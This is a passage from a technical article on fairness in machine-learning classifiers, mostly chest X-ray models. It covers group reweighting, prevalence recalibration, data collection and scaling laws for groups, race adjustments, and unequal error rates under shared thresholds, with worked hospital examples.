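| An attribute is absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Retraining g helped a lot with spurious correlations and rare labels. It did not help when a group was merely rare, as when a hospital has few images of women. Balancing helped such a group slightly when it affected the representation. No method in the benchmark made real progress with groups missing from the training data.

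The results also varied greatly between similar datasets. When the methods had no information about attributes, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert but lowered it from ERM's 68.6% to 67.1% on MIMIC-CXR.

The benchmark covers only part of the fairness problem. In its framework, the features that go with each label stay the same between training and use, and only attributes unrelated to the task change. It therefore has no category for cases such as a disease that looks different in women than in men.

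Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (positive predictive value). A hospital that tracks only worst-group accuracy could end up with many more false alarms.

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose the best version of a model. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter most at this stage. Yang and colleagues found a fairly good substitute: choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the label it predicts least accurately. On six datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports better worst-group accuracy than group DRO and other methods on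 Waterbirds, CelebA and two further datasets, but it still used group labels to select every model.

### Gains that only correct the population mix

Some apparent successes of fairness methods come from correcting for a change in the mix of groups. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers a model trained where a minority makes up 10% of patients and used where it makes up 30%. ERM minimises the average loss for the training population, so it gives the minority too little weight for the new one. A fairness penalty may happen to increase that weight and so improve accuracy in the new population, but reweighting the groups would have achieved this directly.

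They demonstrated this on the Adult income data. Women made up 5% of 1,000 training cases and half of the test cases.

| Method | Accuracy on the test population |
|---|---|
| ERM | 74.8% |
| Penalty for demographic parity | 76.2% |
| Reweighting for the population mix | 77.5% |

The fairness penalty seems to improve accuracy by 1.4 points compared with ERM, but lowers it by 1.3 points compared with a model that corrects the mix. The exact figures are doubtful, because in another of their experiments ERM reached 82.3% with the same number of training cases and only 1% women. Even so, the penalty's apparent effect depends on the baseline, which is a good reason to include a mix-corrected model in any test of a fairness method.

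The full correction isn't always the best one. If women are 5% of the training data and 50% of the target population, each woman's record counts 10 times as much as in the raw data, and the model may learn the quirks of a few individuals. Asiaee and Aryan recommend a compromise, in which the women's share of the total weight is

λ = (1 − γ) · (share in the target population) + γ · (share in the training data)

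The hospital can choose γ by testing several values on held-out data. γ should be larger when the minority sample is small or the groups are similar. With 500 training cases and 1% women, the compromise reached 82.3%, compared with 81.3% for the full correction and 82.1% for ERM.

This argument applies only when the groups' shares of the training data are wrong and everything within each group is the same in training and use. It does not apply if the training data contains a shortcut between group and label that will fail in use. The reweighting also does not change the prevalence of the label within each group, so the link between sex and income remains.

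### Recalibration instead of retraining

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) describes a method that changes neither the training data nor the network. It starts from the observation that an ERM classifier tends to be calibrated for each group in its training data. If 75% of training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax and only 25% of those without one do, the classifier's scores will reflect these rates. On patients for whom drains and disease are unrelated, it will overestimate the probability of pneumothorax in those with a drain and underestimate it in the rest.

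The remedy is to convert all scores to a common prevalence. If π is the prevalence in a group's training data and π* the common one, then

new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

For example, two patients might have X-rays that show nothing relevant except a drain in one of them. Suppose their scores are 0.75 and 0.25, or odds of 3 and 1/3. Converting both scores to a prevalence of 50% gives each patient odds of 1 and a score of 0.5. In practice, the method fits a separate calibration curve for each group on validation data, weighted so that sick and healthy patients count equally.

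The tests used two sets of patients from CheXpert. In the "aligned" set, the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not. In the "misaligned" set, the reverse was true.

| AUROC | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| ERM with recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An AUROC of 0.23 is far worse than chance and means the network usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. After recalibration, the network did equally well on both sets, so it must have learned something about the disease itself. Last-layer retraining reached only 0.45 on the misaligned set.

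The test set contained only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so chance alone could easily move an AUROC of 0.73 by 0.1. The rise from 0.23 is much larger than that, but close comparisons between methods are unreliable. With two frozen foundation models, recalibration raised the misaligned AUROC to almost 0.9 while the aligned one fell to about 0.75, so the correction may have gone too far.

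Someone also has to know whether each new patient has a drain, because the two groups need different curves. The researchers had to train a second network to label drains in CheXpert, and they kept only the images it labeled with the most confidence. A hospital couldn't exclude patients whose labels were uncertain.

### Balancing away a real difference

Equalising prevalence between patients with and without drains makes sense because the link between drain and disease will not hold for untreated patients. Doing the same for men and women is a mistake if the disease really is more common in one sex.

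Suppose the 40% and 10% in the hospital's data are correct and will stay the same. A certain shadow appears on 60% of sick patients' X-rays and 20% of healthy patients', in both sexes. The image also reveals the patient's sex, as chest X-rays do. An ERM classifier can then learn the true risk for each kind of patient. After joint balancing, sex no longer helps to predict the disease, so the classifier learns a single figure for each finding:

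| Patients | Number | Really sick | True risk | Score after joint balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the shadow | 216 | 144 | 67% | 54% |
| Men without it | 384 | 96 | 25% | 16% |
| Women with the shadow | 96 | 24 | 25% | 54% |
| Women without it | 304 | 16 | 5% | 16% |

The new scores add up to 179 sick men and 101 sick women, but the actual numbers are 240 and 40. A doctor who treats anyone with a score above 50% would treat all 96 women with the shadow, although three quarters of them are healthy.

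Calibration again conflicts with equal error rates here. The balanced classifier satisfies equalized odds, while the ERM classifier would miss every sick woman at a threshold of 50%. Lowering that threshold for women would let the hospital find more sick women without distorting the risks that doctors see.

In this example, joint balancing does damage only if the image reveals sex. If it did not, ERM would already give everyone with the shadow a score of 54%, and joint balancing would change nothing.

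A hospital that has already trained on balanced data can correct the scores by applying the earlier formula in reverse. For a woman with the shadow, odds of 1.17 at a prevalence of 28% become odds of 0.33 at a prevalence of 10%, which gives the correct risk of 25%. The hospital needs to know each patient's sex and the true prevalence in each sex where it uses the classifier. The correction is exact only if prevalence is the sole difference between the groups. If the shadow were also rarer among sick women than among sick men, the converted scores would still be wrong.

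## Collecting more data from a group

Reweighting cannot add to the hospital's 40 images of sick women. Collecting new images would be expensive, so the hospital wants to know in advance whether they would narrow the gap between men and women. That depends on what kind of error the classifier makes.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's average error into three parts. One can imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of patients.

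- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded inputs.
- Bias is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction, over all these samples, differs from the best possible one.
- Variance is the error that arises because the model's predictions change from one sample to the next.

For squared error, the noise, bias and variance terms add up to the expected error. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray are sick. The best score for them is 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is noise. If the trained models give these patients an average score of 0.6, bias adds (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If the scores vary between training samples with a standard deviation of 0.2, variance adds 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.26.

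Collecting data from more patients of the same kind reduces the variance, which in this example could lower the error to 0.22 at best. A more flexible model can reduce the bias. Reducing the noise requires new measurements of each patient, such as a second X-ray from another angle. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, then without more information about each patient, a model can have equal error in both groups only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictor.

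A developer can estimate how much variance remains by training on larger and larger subsets of the data and plotting a learning curve of each group's error. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people in the Adult income data, the gap between men and women in false negative rate (the share of high earners the model missed) shrank by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that gaps of about four percentage points in false negative rate and eight in false positive rate would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

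They then looked for subgroups with an especially large gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other jobs, it missed 54% and 46%. This may be because the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, recording more detailed job categories might help more than collecting data from more people.

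A group's size can also be a poor guide to a model's error on that group. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

Collecting more data does not reveal whether a gap is spurious. If the drain shortcut is present throughout the hospital's archive, a larger sample from it only lets the classifier learn the shortcut more precisely.

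### A scaling law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's loss depends on the training data:

loss of group g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from all groups together. Adding a case from the group shrinks both the first and second terms, while adding one from another group shrinks only the second. More data does not reduce the floor δ. If the hospital fitted a separate model for each sex, τ would be zero, because men's images could not help the women's model. If sex made no difference to the task, σ would be zero, and an image of a man would help the model on women as much as an image of a woman.

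Suppose σ² = 4, p = 0.5 and τ = 0 for two groups, with floors of 0.10 and 0.25:

| | Loss with 1,000 cases per group | Loss with 10,000 cases per group | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.226 | 0.140 | 0.10 |
| Group 2 | 0.376 | 0.290 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The extra data lowers the loss a lot for both groups, but the gap between them does not change. Even unlimited data from group 2 would leave its loss above the 0.226 that group 1 reached with 1,000 cases. More data can close a gap that comes only from scarce data. For example, if both floors were 0.10, and group 1 had 10,000 cases and group 2 had 1,000, the gap would be 0.086, and another 9,000 cases from group 2 would close it.

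The formula also implies diminishing returns. With these values, adding 1,000 cases lowers a group's loss by 0.037 if it already has 1,000, but by only 0.002 if it has 10,000. Rolf and colleagues use this to prove that small groups should often get more than their population share of the training data, even if the only aim is a low average loss across the population. If the groups have the same σ and a p of 0.5, a minority that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data.

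The formula's parameters are hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues drew pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half about history and half about fantasy, and used each to estimate the best mix for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower loss for the worse-off genre than equal or population shares did. But a hospital would have only one pilot sample, so it should treat the result as a rough guide.

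### What happens when a group's share changes

Alloula and colleagues found the same instability when they fitted the formula to chest X-rays. For one sex, the estimate of τ was about 3,100, with a standard deviation of about 13,700. They instead used a simpler measure, which was how a group's performance changes as its share of the training data, called its allocation, rises from 0% to 100%.

They first trained a network on a random part of a dataset. For each attribute, such as sex, they then made eleven new training sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained the network further on each set, adjusting either the whole network or only its last layer, and fitted a straight line to each group's results. Each figure comes from nine runs.

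The first experiment used handwritten digits, where the result could be predicted. A network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and half the digits were red and half green. Colour is irrelevant to this task, but the network has to recognise a 7 to know that it is odd. Accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many red digits the network had seen. Accuracy on digits below 5 fell sharply when the training data contained few of them, and the same was true of the higher digits. The colour groups and the digit groups had the same size, the same share of even digits and the same initial accuracy, so none of these could explain the difference.

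The slopes for real data varied just as much. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) as a group's share rises from 0% to 100%. Each figure is the average for the two groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Attribute | Whole network adjusted | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs on X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
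| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Race (white or not) | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cancer in skin photographs | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Random halves | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Abuse in online comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The random halves are a useful check because their slope should be zero. A slope of one point in the skin data therefore means little. The 5.8-point slope for sex is much larger, so a demographic group's share can matter for one kind of image and hardly at all for another.

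Because the total number of images stayed fixed, every added image of a woman replaced an image of a man. A flat slope therefore means that images of women improve performance on women no more than images of men do. A larger training set could still help both sexes.

### Explanations that do not hold up

Alloula and colleagues tested three signs that developers often assume show which group will benefit most from extra data: the group is rare in the original training data, the model does badly on it, or its labels are very unbalanced. They compared each sign with the slope of the loss, which registers smaller changes than accuracy does, and none predicted the slopes in every dataset. In the skin data, all the correlations were close to zero. In the X-ray data, only initial accuracy had a significant correlation, of 0.52. Patients with support devices such as tubes made up about a fifth of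 the X-ray data, but increasing their share in the later training sets did not reduce the model's loss on them.

In the online comments, by contrast, the slope had a correlation of 0.93 with initial accuracy and −0.95 with label balance, and the groups on which the model initially performed worst gained the most. The usual assumptions are therefore sometimes right but unreliable.

### Latent separation as a predictor

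Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the data matters when the network represents the groups differently. They measure this difference by latent separation, the distance between the groups' representations among cases with the same label. Their main measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

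They support the idea with a theorem. Suppose the network h is fixed, and the total variation between the groups' representations is at most ε for each label. Two classifiers trained on different mixes of groups then satisfy

change in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The proof takes a few steps:

1. With h fixed, a classifier does nothing more than mark out a region of possible representations and flag every case that falls inside it.
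2. Among cases with the same label, the chance of falling inside any region differs by at most ε between the groups, so each group's chance is within ε of the chance for everyone with that label.
3. Each group's balanced accuracy is therefore within ε of the overall figure, for both classifiers.
4. A switch from one classifier to the other can add at most ε twice, on top of the change in overall accuracy.

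If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.102. The theorem does not establish whether the accuracy of groups that are far apart depends on the mix.

The real separation can also be larger than the measured one. A representation contains hundreds of numbers, and Alloula and colleagues computed the total variation for each number separately and averaged the results. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both sexes, but the two numbers are always equal for sick women and always different for sick men. The measured separation is 0, although the two groups do not overlap. Small samples make the estimate too high. In the skin data, which had only 1,000 test images, even random halves appeared more than 0.25 apart.

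Even with this rough measure, greater separation correlated with steeper slopes in all three real datasets when only the last layer changed. When the whole network changed, or when training started from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The lowest could easily be due to chance, since each dataset had only 5 to 11 attributes. In the comments data, two older explanations fit about as well as separation does.

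To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty to the first round of training on X-rays, which pulled together the average representations of frontal and side views with the same label. Across five attributes, separation fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, a loss of 5.7 points to remove a one-point effect. The theorem cannot explain the result either, because its limit on the change in accuracy is still 1.74 at a separation of 0.87, and accuracy cannot change by more than 1. The penalty may have made the network worse at recognising disease in general, which left less for the mix of groups to affect. Alloula and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

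The idea may still be useful for planning. Alloula and colleagues ran chest X-rays through two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images, and measured the separation before any further training. It was greatest for attributes of the imaging, such as the view, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. They predicted that the benefit of balancing the data would follow the same order. Balancing by view or scanner type then raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. A hospital could do the same calculation with a few thousand labelled images before deciding which new images to buy.

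### Whether stable separation means a genuine shift

Adjusting the whole network could have changed the separation between the groups' representations, but Alloula and colleagues found that it stayed about the same whatever the mix of groups. They attribute this to "the non-spurious nature of these subgroup shifts". Fluid around the lungs looks different from the front and from the side, so any network that does well on both views has to represent them differently.

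That is plausible for X-ray views, but stable separation is weak evidence that a shift is genuine, because changing a group's share of the data does not change how strongly the group, or a shortcut within it, is associated with the label. In the invented hospital, 80 of 100 sick men and 50 of 100 sick women have a drain. If the representation recorded only whether a drain was present, the shift would be spurious, and the separation between sick men and sick women would be 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. It would stay at 0.30 whether women made up a tenth of the training data or nine tenths, because the drain would be a good clue in every mix. The separation would be just as stable at 0.30 if the representation instead recorded large air pockets, found in the same shares of sick men and women, even though that shift would be genuine.

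The digit experiment does not help here, because colour was unrelated to the label and so could not serve as a shortcut. If instead 90% of the red digits were even and 90% of the green ones were odd, a network would probably learn to use colour, and would keep using it if the share of red digits rose from 20% to 80%. Red and green digits with the same label would then lie far apart in every mix, even though the link between colour and label was spurious by design.

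The networks had already learned from similar data, so further training may not have changed their representations much, which would be a simpler explanation for the stable separation. The attributes with the greatest separation also mostly concerned the imaging. Even if the inference were right for views and scanners, it would reveal little about sex or race in chest X-rays, where the separation was small.

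A better experiment would keep each group's share fixed and vary the correlation between drains and disease. The hospital could build three training sets, each half men and half women, with the same number of sick patients. Drains would be much more common among the sick in the first set, equally common among sick and healthy patients of each sex in the second, and more common among the healthy in the third. The hospital would then train a network from scratch on each set and measure the separation between sick men and sick women on the same test images.

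If the separation mostly disappears in the second set, it came from the drain. If it stays the same in all three, drains are not the cause, though another shortcut could be. The hospital would then need to repeat the test with other possible shortcuts and check which network does best on patients who have not yet had treatment. Running the procedure first on the digits with correlated colours would show whether it can detect a known shortcut.

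### Speech and dialect

Speech recognition offers some of the clearest cases in which a group needs its own data. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on software for emergency calls. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes such gaps mainly to training data that consist largely of Standard American English and come disproportionately from white speakers.

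Koenecke and colleagues traced the gap to the part of the systems that processes sound, not the part that predicts which words follow each other. This fits a presentation shift, in which the same word sounds different in two dialects. The difference is genuine, and reweighting the data cannot help a system learn sounds that the data doesn't contain.

Figures for Jamaican Patois show how much new recordings can do. Madden and colleagues collected about 43 hours of it and tested Whisper, a widely used speech model that comes in several sizes. According to *TRIDENT*, the large version had a word error rate of 89% without further training, while the smaller medium version reached 30% after training on Patois. Madden and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, in which M is the size of the model and D the amount of data:

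word error rate = 158.06 · M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

*TRIDENT* concludes from this that more data helps more than a bigger model, but the difference is tiny. Doubling the data cuts the error rate by 17%, and doubling the size of the model cuts it by 16%. Halving the error rate through data alone would take about 13 times as many recordings. The formula also sets no lower limit on the error rate, so it may be too optimistic for large amounts of data.

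The benefit of new recordings depends on which speakers they come from. A study that *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes compared four varieties of English from the Pacific Northwest. Error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the field, notes that African American English itself differs by region, age and gender, and that standard training data often miss these differences. A company that recorded only young Black speakers in one city could improve its average accuracy for Black speakers and still serve older ones elsewhere badly.

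### Harder groups and wrong labels

More data from a group has less effect on the gap when the task is harder for that group. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) studied how the task's difficulty for a group interacts with that group's share of the data. They found that equal shares did not always give the fairest result, and they attribute this to the task being harder for some groups than others.

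To see why from the scaling law, suppose the hospital can afford 10,000 images in total and the two groups have the same floors as before, 0.10 and 0.25.

| Split of the 10,000 images | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.157 | 0.307 |
| 439 and 9,561 | 0.291 | 0.291 |

The second split makes the groups equal, but group 2 gains only 0.016 while group 1 loses 0.134, which is levelling down through data collection.

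It can be difficult to establish whether the task really is harder for one group, as Weng and colleagues' experiments on pneumothorax show. Differences in difficulty can also hide a model's failures. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that members of poorer groups tend to see a doctor late, when their disease may be more advanced and easier to detect, so a model may seem to serve them well even though it would miss their early cases.

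Wrong labels can do more damage than missing data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) tested eight combinations of dataset and attribute, removing a disadvantaged group from the training data but keeping it in the test data. In five of the eight, the difference in true positive rates between the groups did not change significantly. One explanation, from a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, is that a group can be rare in the data without being harmed by it, as long as the link between inputs and labels is similar in all groups.

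In the NIH chest X-rays, the difference between men and women rose from 0.01 to 0.06 when the training data contained no women. It rose to 0.09 when the data included all the women but a fifth of the sick ones were labeled "healthy". Ceccon and colleagues conclude that with such labels it may be better to leave the group out. Their evidence is thin, because only one of the eight results, for unmarried people in the Adult income data, was clearly larger than its standard deviation. The comparison is still a good reason for the hospital to have experts check a sample of women's labels before it pays for more images with labels from the same source.

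### Data from other places

If the hospital has no more images of women to label, it has to get them from somewhere else, which can create a new shortcut. Suppose it has images of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 10% of each group are sick. It then adds images of 4,000 women from a screening clinic, where only 1% are sick. In the training data, 140 of 5,000 women are now sick, or 2.8%, while the share among men is still 10%. Unless the network can distinguish the clinic's images from the hospital's, it will learn that women rarely have the disease and underestimate the odds for the hospital's female patients by a factor of almost four. The extra data would then make the classifier miss more sick women.

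If the network can tell the two sources apart, it can use the source as a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined four public chest X-ray collections in pairs and trained models for nine labels. In 43% of settings, training on data from two hospitals led to lower worst-group accuracy, measured over both hospitals, than training on data from one.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) call this problem *The Data Addition Dilemma*. A larger training set improves a model, but each new source can make the training data less like the patients the model will serve. They studied records from intensive care units in the United States and found that extra data sometimes lowered overall accuracy, or accuracy for the worst-served group. They suggested choosing sources whose patients resemble those at the hospital that will use the model.

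In a follow-up, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found that this advice is unreliable for individual groups. For each of 12 hospitals in the same records, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, then added as many as 1,000 from another hospital. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy for white and Black patients and lowered it for those recorded as "other". At another, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell even when the added patients came from the same hospital.

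Tan and colleagues tested three ways to pick a source for a given group: the one with the highest share of that group, the one with the most members of it, or the one whose members were hardest for a classifier to distinguish from the hospital's own. None had a statistically significant relation to the change in the group's accuracy. But each test used only 400 patients, so a group that made up a tenth of them had 40 members, and one extra error would change its accuracy by 2.5 points. The tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

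Accuracy did correlate with the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, since the two shares can differ only if the model makes errors. But it suggests a simple check on any new data source, which is to compare how common the outcome is there and where the model will be used, separately for each group. Tan and colleagues got the best results when they added data and then recalibrated the scores. In the screening clinic example, recalibrating on the hospital's own patients could correct the women's odds if done separately for each sex.

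## Modelling real differences, and judging whether they are fair

Recalibrating scores separately for women and men is a mild way of letting a model treat them differently. When the shift between groups is genuine, the hospital can go further by giving the classifier the patient's sex, training a separate classifier for each sex, or setting separate thresholds. It can also measure whatever causes the difference and use that instead of sex.

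### When knowing the group helps

Under every basic shift except covariate shift, the label still depends on the group once the input is known, so knowing the group can improve predictions. For an ideal model, the possible improvement in average squared error is

E[(P(Y = 1 ∣ X, A) − P(Y = 1 ∣ X))²]

The improvement is close to zero when the input already reveals the group, as chest X-rays do for sex. In the earlier example, a flagged patient had a 67% chance of being sick in one group and 47% in the other, and a model without the group predicts 59% for both. By the formula, leaving out the group adds only 0.009 to the average error among flagged patients, on top of an unavoidable 0.233, even though individual scores are off by about 8 percentage points in one group and 12 in the other.

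Knowing a person's group can also improve prediction when records are less complete for one group than another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants and made no difference among Black participants. This is probably because Black participants' family histories were less complete, so a record of "no family history" was weaker evidence of low risk.

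A model without race applied the same moderate effect of family history to everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. Zink and colleagues then added race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The scores became better calibrated for both groups, and Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so a team that looked only at ranking would have seen little reason to include race.

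### What it costs a small group

Group attributes can lower the average error and still raise the error of one group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, illustrate this with a simple additive model, which adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female:

| Group | True condition | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
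|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 healthy | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 sick | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 sick | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 healthy | 0 | 0 |

The model can flag young men and older women only by treating being young and being female as signs of disease. Young women have both traits, so it wrongly flags all of them. Total errors still fall from 50 to 24, so ordinary training selects this model.

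Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a test that they call fair use. If R_g is the error in group g, h₀ the model without group attributes and h_g the predictions meant for group g, then every group should satisfy

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every other group g′

In other words, nobody should get better predictions by withholding their group or lying about it. On data from 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex to a logistic regression lowered overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. Those groups had only 123 and 49 members, so this means about three more errors among the women and one or two among the men. The wider evidence is stronger, because in four of six clinical datasets, models failed this test for at least one group by a statistically significant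 margin.

Separate models avoid the problem of the additive score, but each has less data to learn from. On the apnoea data, they cut overall test error by seven percentage points, but while error fell by almost 22 points for one group, it rose by about 8 for another. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group predictions from the model that serves it best, which may be the one without group attributes.

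Finding out which model that is also takes data. With k yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^k groups (*When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, 2025). If 1,000 test patients are split by four attributes, the groups average about 62 patients each, and a single mistake changes a group's error rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The invented hospital has only 40 training images of sick women, so training a separate network for women would be risky. It would be safer to share the large network h and fit only the small final part g separately for each sex.

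### Measuring the cause instead of the group

A group attribute often stands in for something unmeasured. Doctors interpret a lung test by comparing how much air a patient breathes out with the normal amount for similar people, and the formulas for that normal amount have traditionally included race. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that could replace race, using data on 159,893 adults without lung disease from UK Biobank and NHANES, an American health survey.

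Standing height explained only 5% of the difference in lung volume between Black and white Americans. Sitting height, which reflects the length of the trunk, explained up to 26% of what remained. Including it and waist circumference made the predictions for Black Americans more accurate and left race with little to add:

| Body measurements in the formula | Average error for Black participants in NHANES | Further reduction from adding race |
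|---|---|---|
| Standing height | 0.62 litres | 29.5% |
| Standing and sitting height | 0.55 litres | 20.5% |
| Both heights and waist | 0.47 litres | 0.9% |

The three measurements replaced race less completely in UK Biobank, which supplied the training data. There, adding race to a formula that already included all three still cut the error for Black participants by 40%. The 0.9% figure may therefore be partly due to a race adjustment learned in Britain transferring badly to the United States. For Hispanic Americans, whom the British categories did not cover, adding race to the full formula raised the error by 36%.

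Better measurements seem the best option when they exist, because a patient's trunk length doesn't depend on how a census classifies them. But taking them adds time or expense for every patient, and researchers may not know what to measure. Shah and colleagues found that current income, education and exposure to smoke explained almost none of the difference after accounting for body size. Childhood conditions may matter more but are hard to reconstruct.

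### Unequal error rates under perfect risk estimates

Suppose a hospital knows everyone's risk exactly and flags anyone whose risk is above 30%. Each of two groups has 1,000 people (the numbers are invented):

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk people | 800 with a 5% risk | 600 with a 10% risk |
| Higher-risk people | 200 with an 80% risk | 400 with a 35% risk |
| Number sick | 40 + 160 = 200 | 60 + 140 = 200 |
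| Sick people flagged | 160/200 = 80% | 140/200 = 70% |
| Healthy people flagged | 40/800 = 5% | 260/800 = 32.5% |

The disease is equally common in both groups, the risk estimates are perfect, and two people with the same risk always get the same treatment. Yet an auditor would find that the hospital misses more sick people in group 2 and raises far more false alarms there. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The threshold concerns people at the margin, whose risk is close to 30%, but the error rates average over everyone above or below it. Groups with different distributions of risk will usually have different averages.

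Real image models also have unequal error rates at a shared threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 133 models for X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. At each of the two hospitals that record race, none of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant racial difference in AUROC or sensitivity. But the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

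Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from white patients. It caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. Changing the network hardly helped. The typical racial difference in false-positive rates within hospitals was 9.2 percentage points for publicly available networks, 9.6 for networks trained on racially balanced images and 9.3 for a network with random weights.

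The "none of 117" result for ranking is weaker than it looks, because the test Lotfinia and colleagues used could have missed a moderate difference. When they added enough noise to one group's scores to create a typical AUROC gap of 0.04, the test detected it only a quarter of the time.

### Thresholds by group

The study does not establish why the error rates differ. The groups may have different distributions of risk, as in the table, or their scores may be miscalibrated. The cause matters to anyone who wants to set a separate threshold for each group. If a score of 0.2 means a 30% risk for a woman and a 20% risk for a man, a lower threshold for women corrects for the miscalibration. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, separate thresholds mean treating a woman and refusing a man who is equally likely to be sick. A hospital should check calibration in each group before changing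 the threshold.

In the invented pneumothorax classifier, the women's scores were shifted lower. Lowering their threshold to match would find 82 of the 100 sick women instead of 70, but would raise false alarms among the 900 healthy women from 45 to about 95. Nothing would change for men. That seems a good trade for a disease that can kill. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any threshold method, but they cite a study by Lotter that narrowed a racial gap in missed disease by setting a threshold for each X-ray view, without needing the patient's race.

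The law sometimes rules out the direct approach. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set different cut-off scores on job tests by race or sex. Doctors have more freedom, but many are uneasy about using race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes a computer prompt, "Black, White, or other?", that interrupted each estimate of a patient's heart disease risk. New guidelines for estimating that risk are race-neutral.

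### How levelling down happens

Suppose a rule requires the hospital with perfect risk estimates to flag the same share of sick people in both groups. There are two simple ways to close the gap between 80% and 70%:

| Change | Sick people found | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 200 more people in group 2, each with a 10% risk | 20 more | 180 more | 160 more |
| Stop flagging 25 people in group 1, each with an 80% risk | 20 fewer | 5 fewer | 15 more |

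The second change lowers accuracy much less than the first. But it makes the groups equal by leaving 20 more sick people without treatment, and it helps nobody in group 2.

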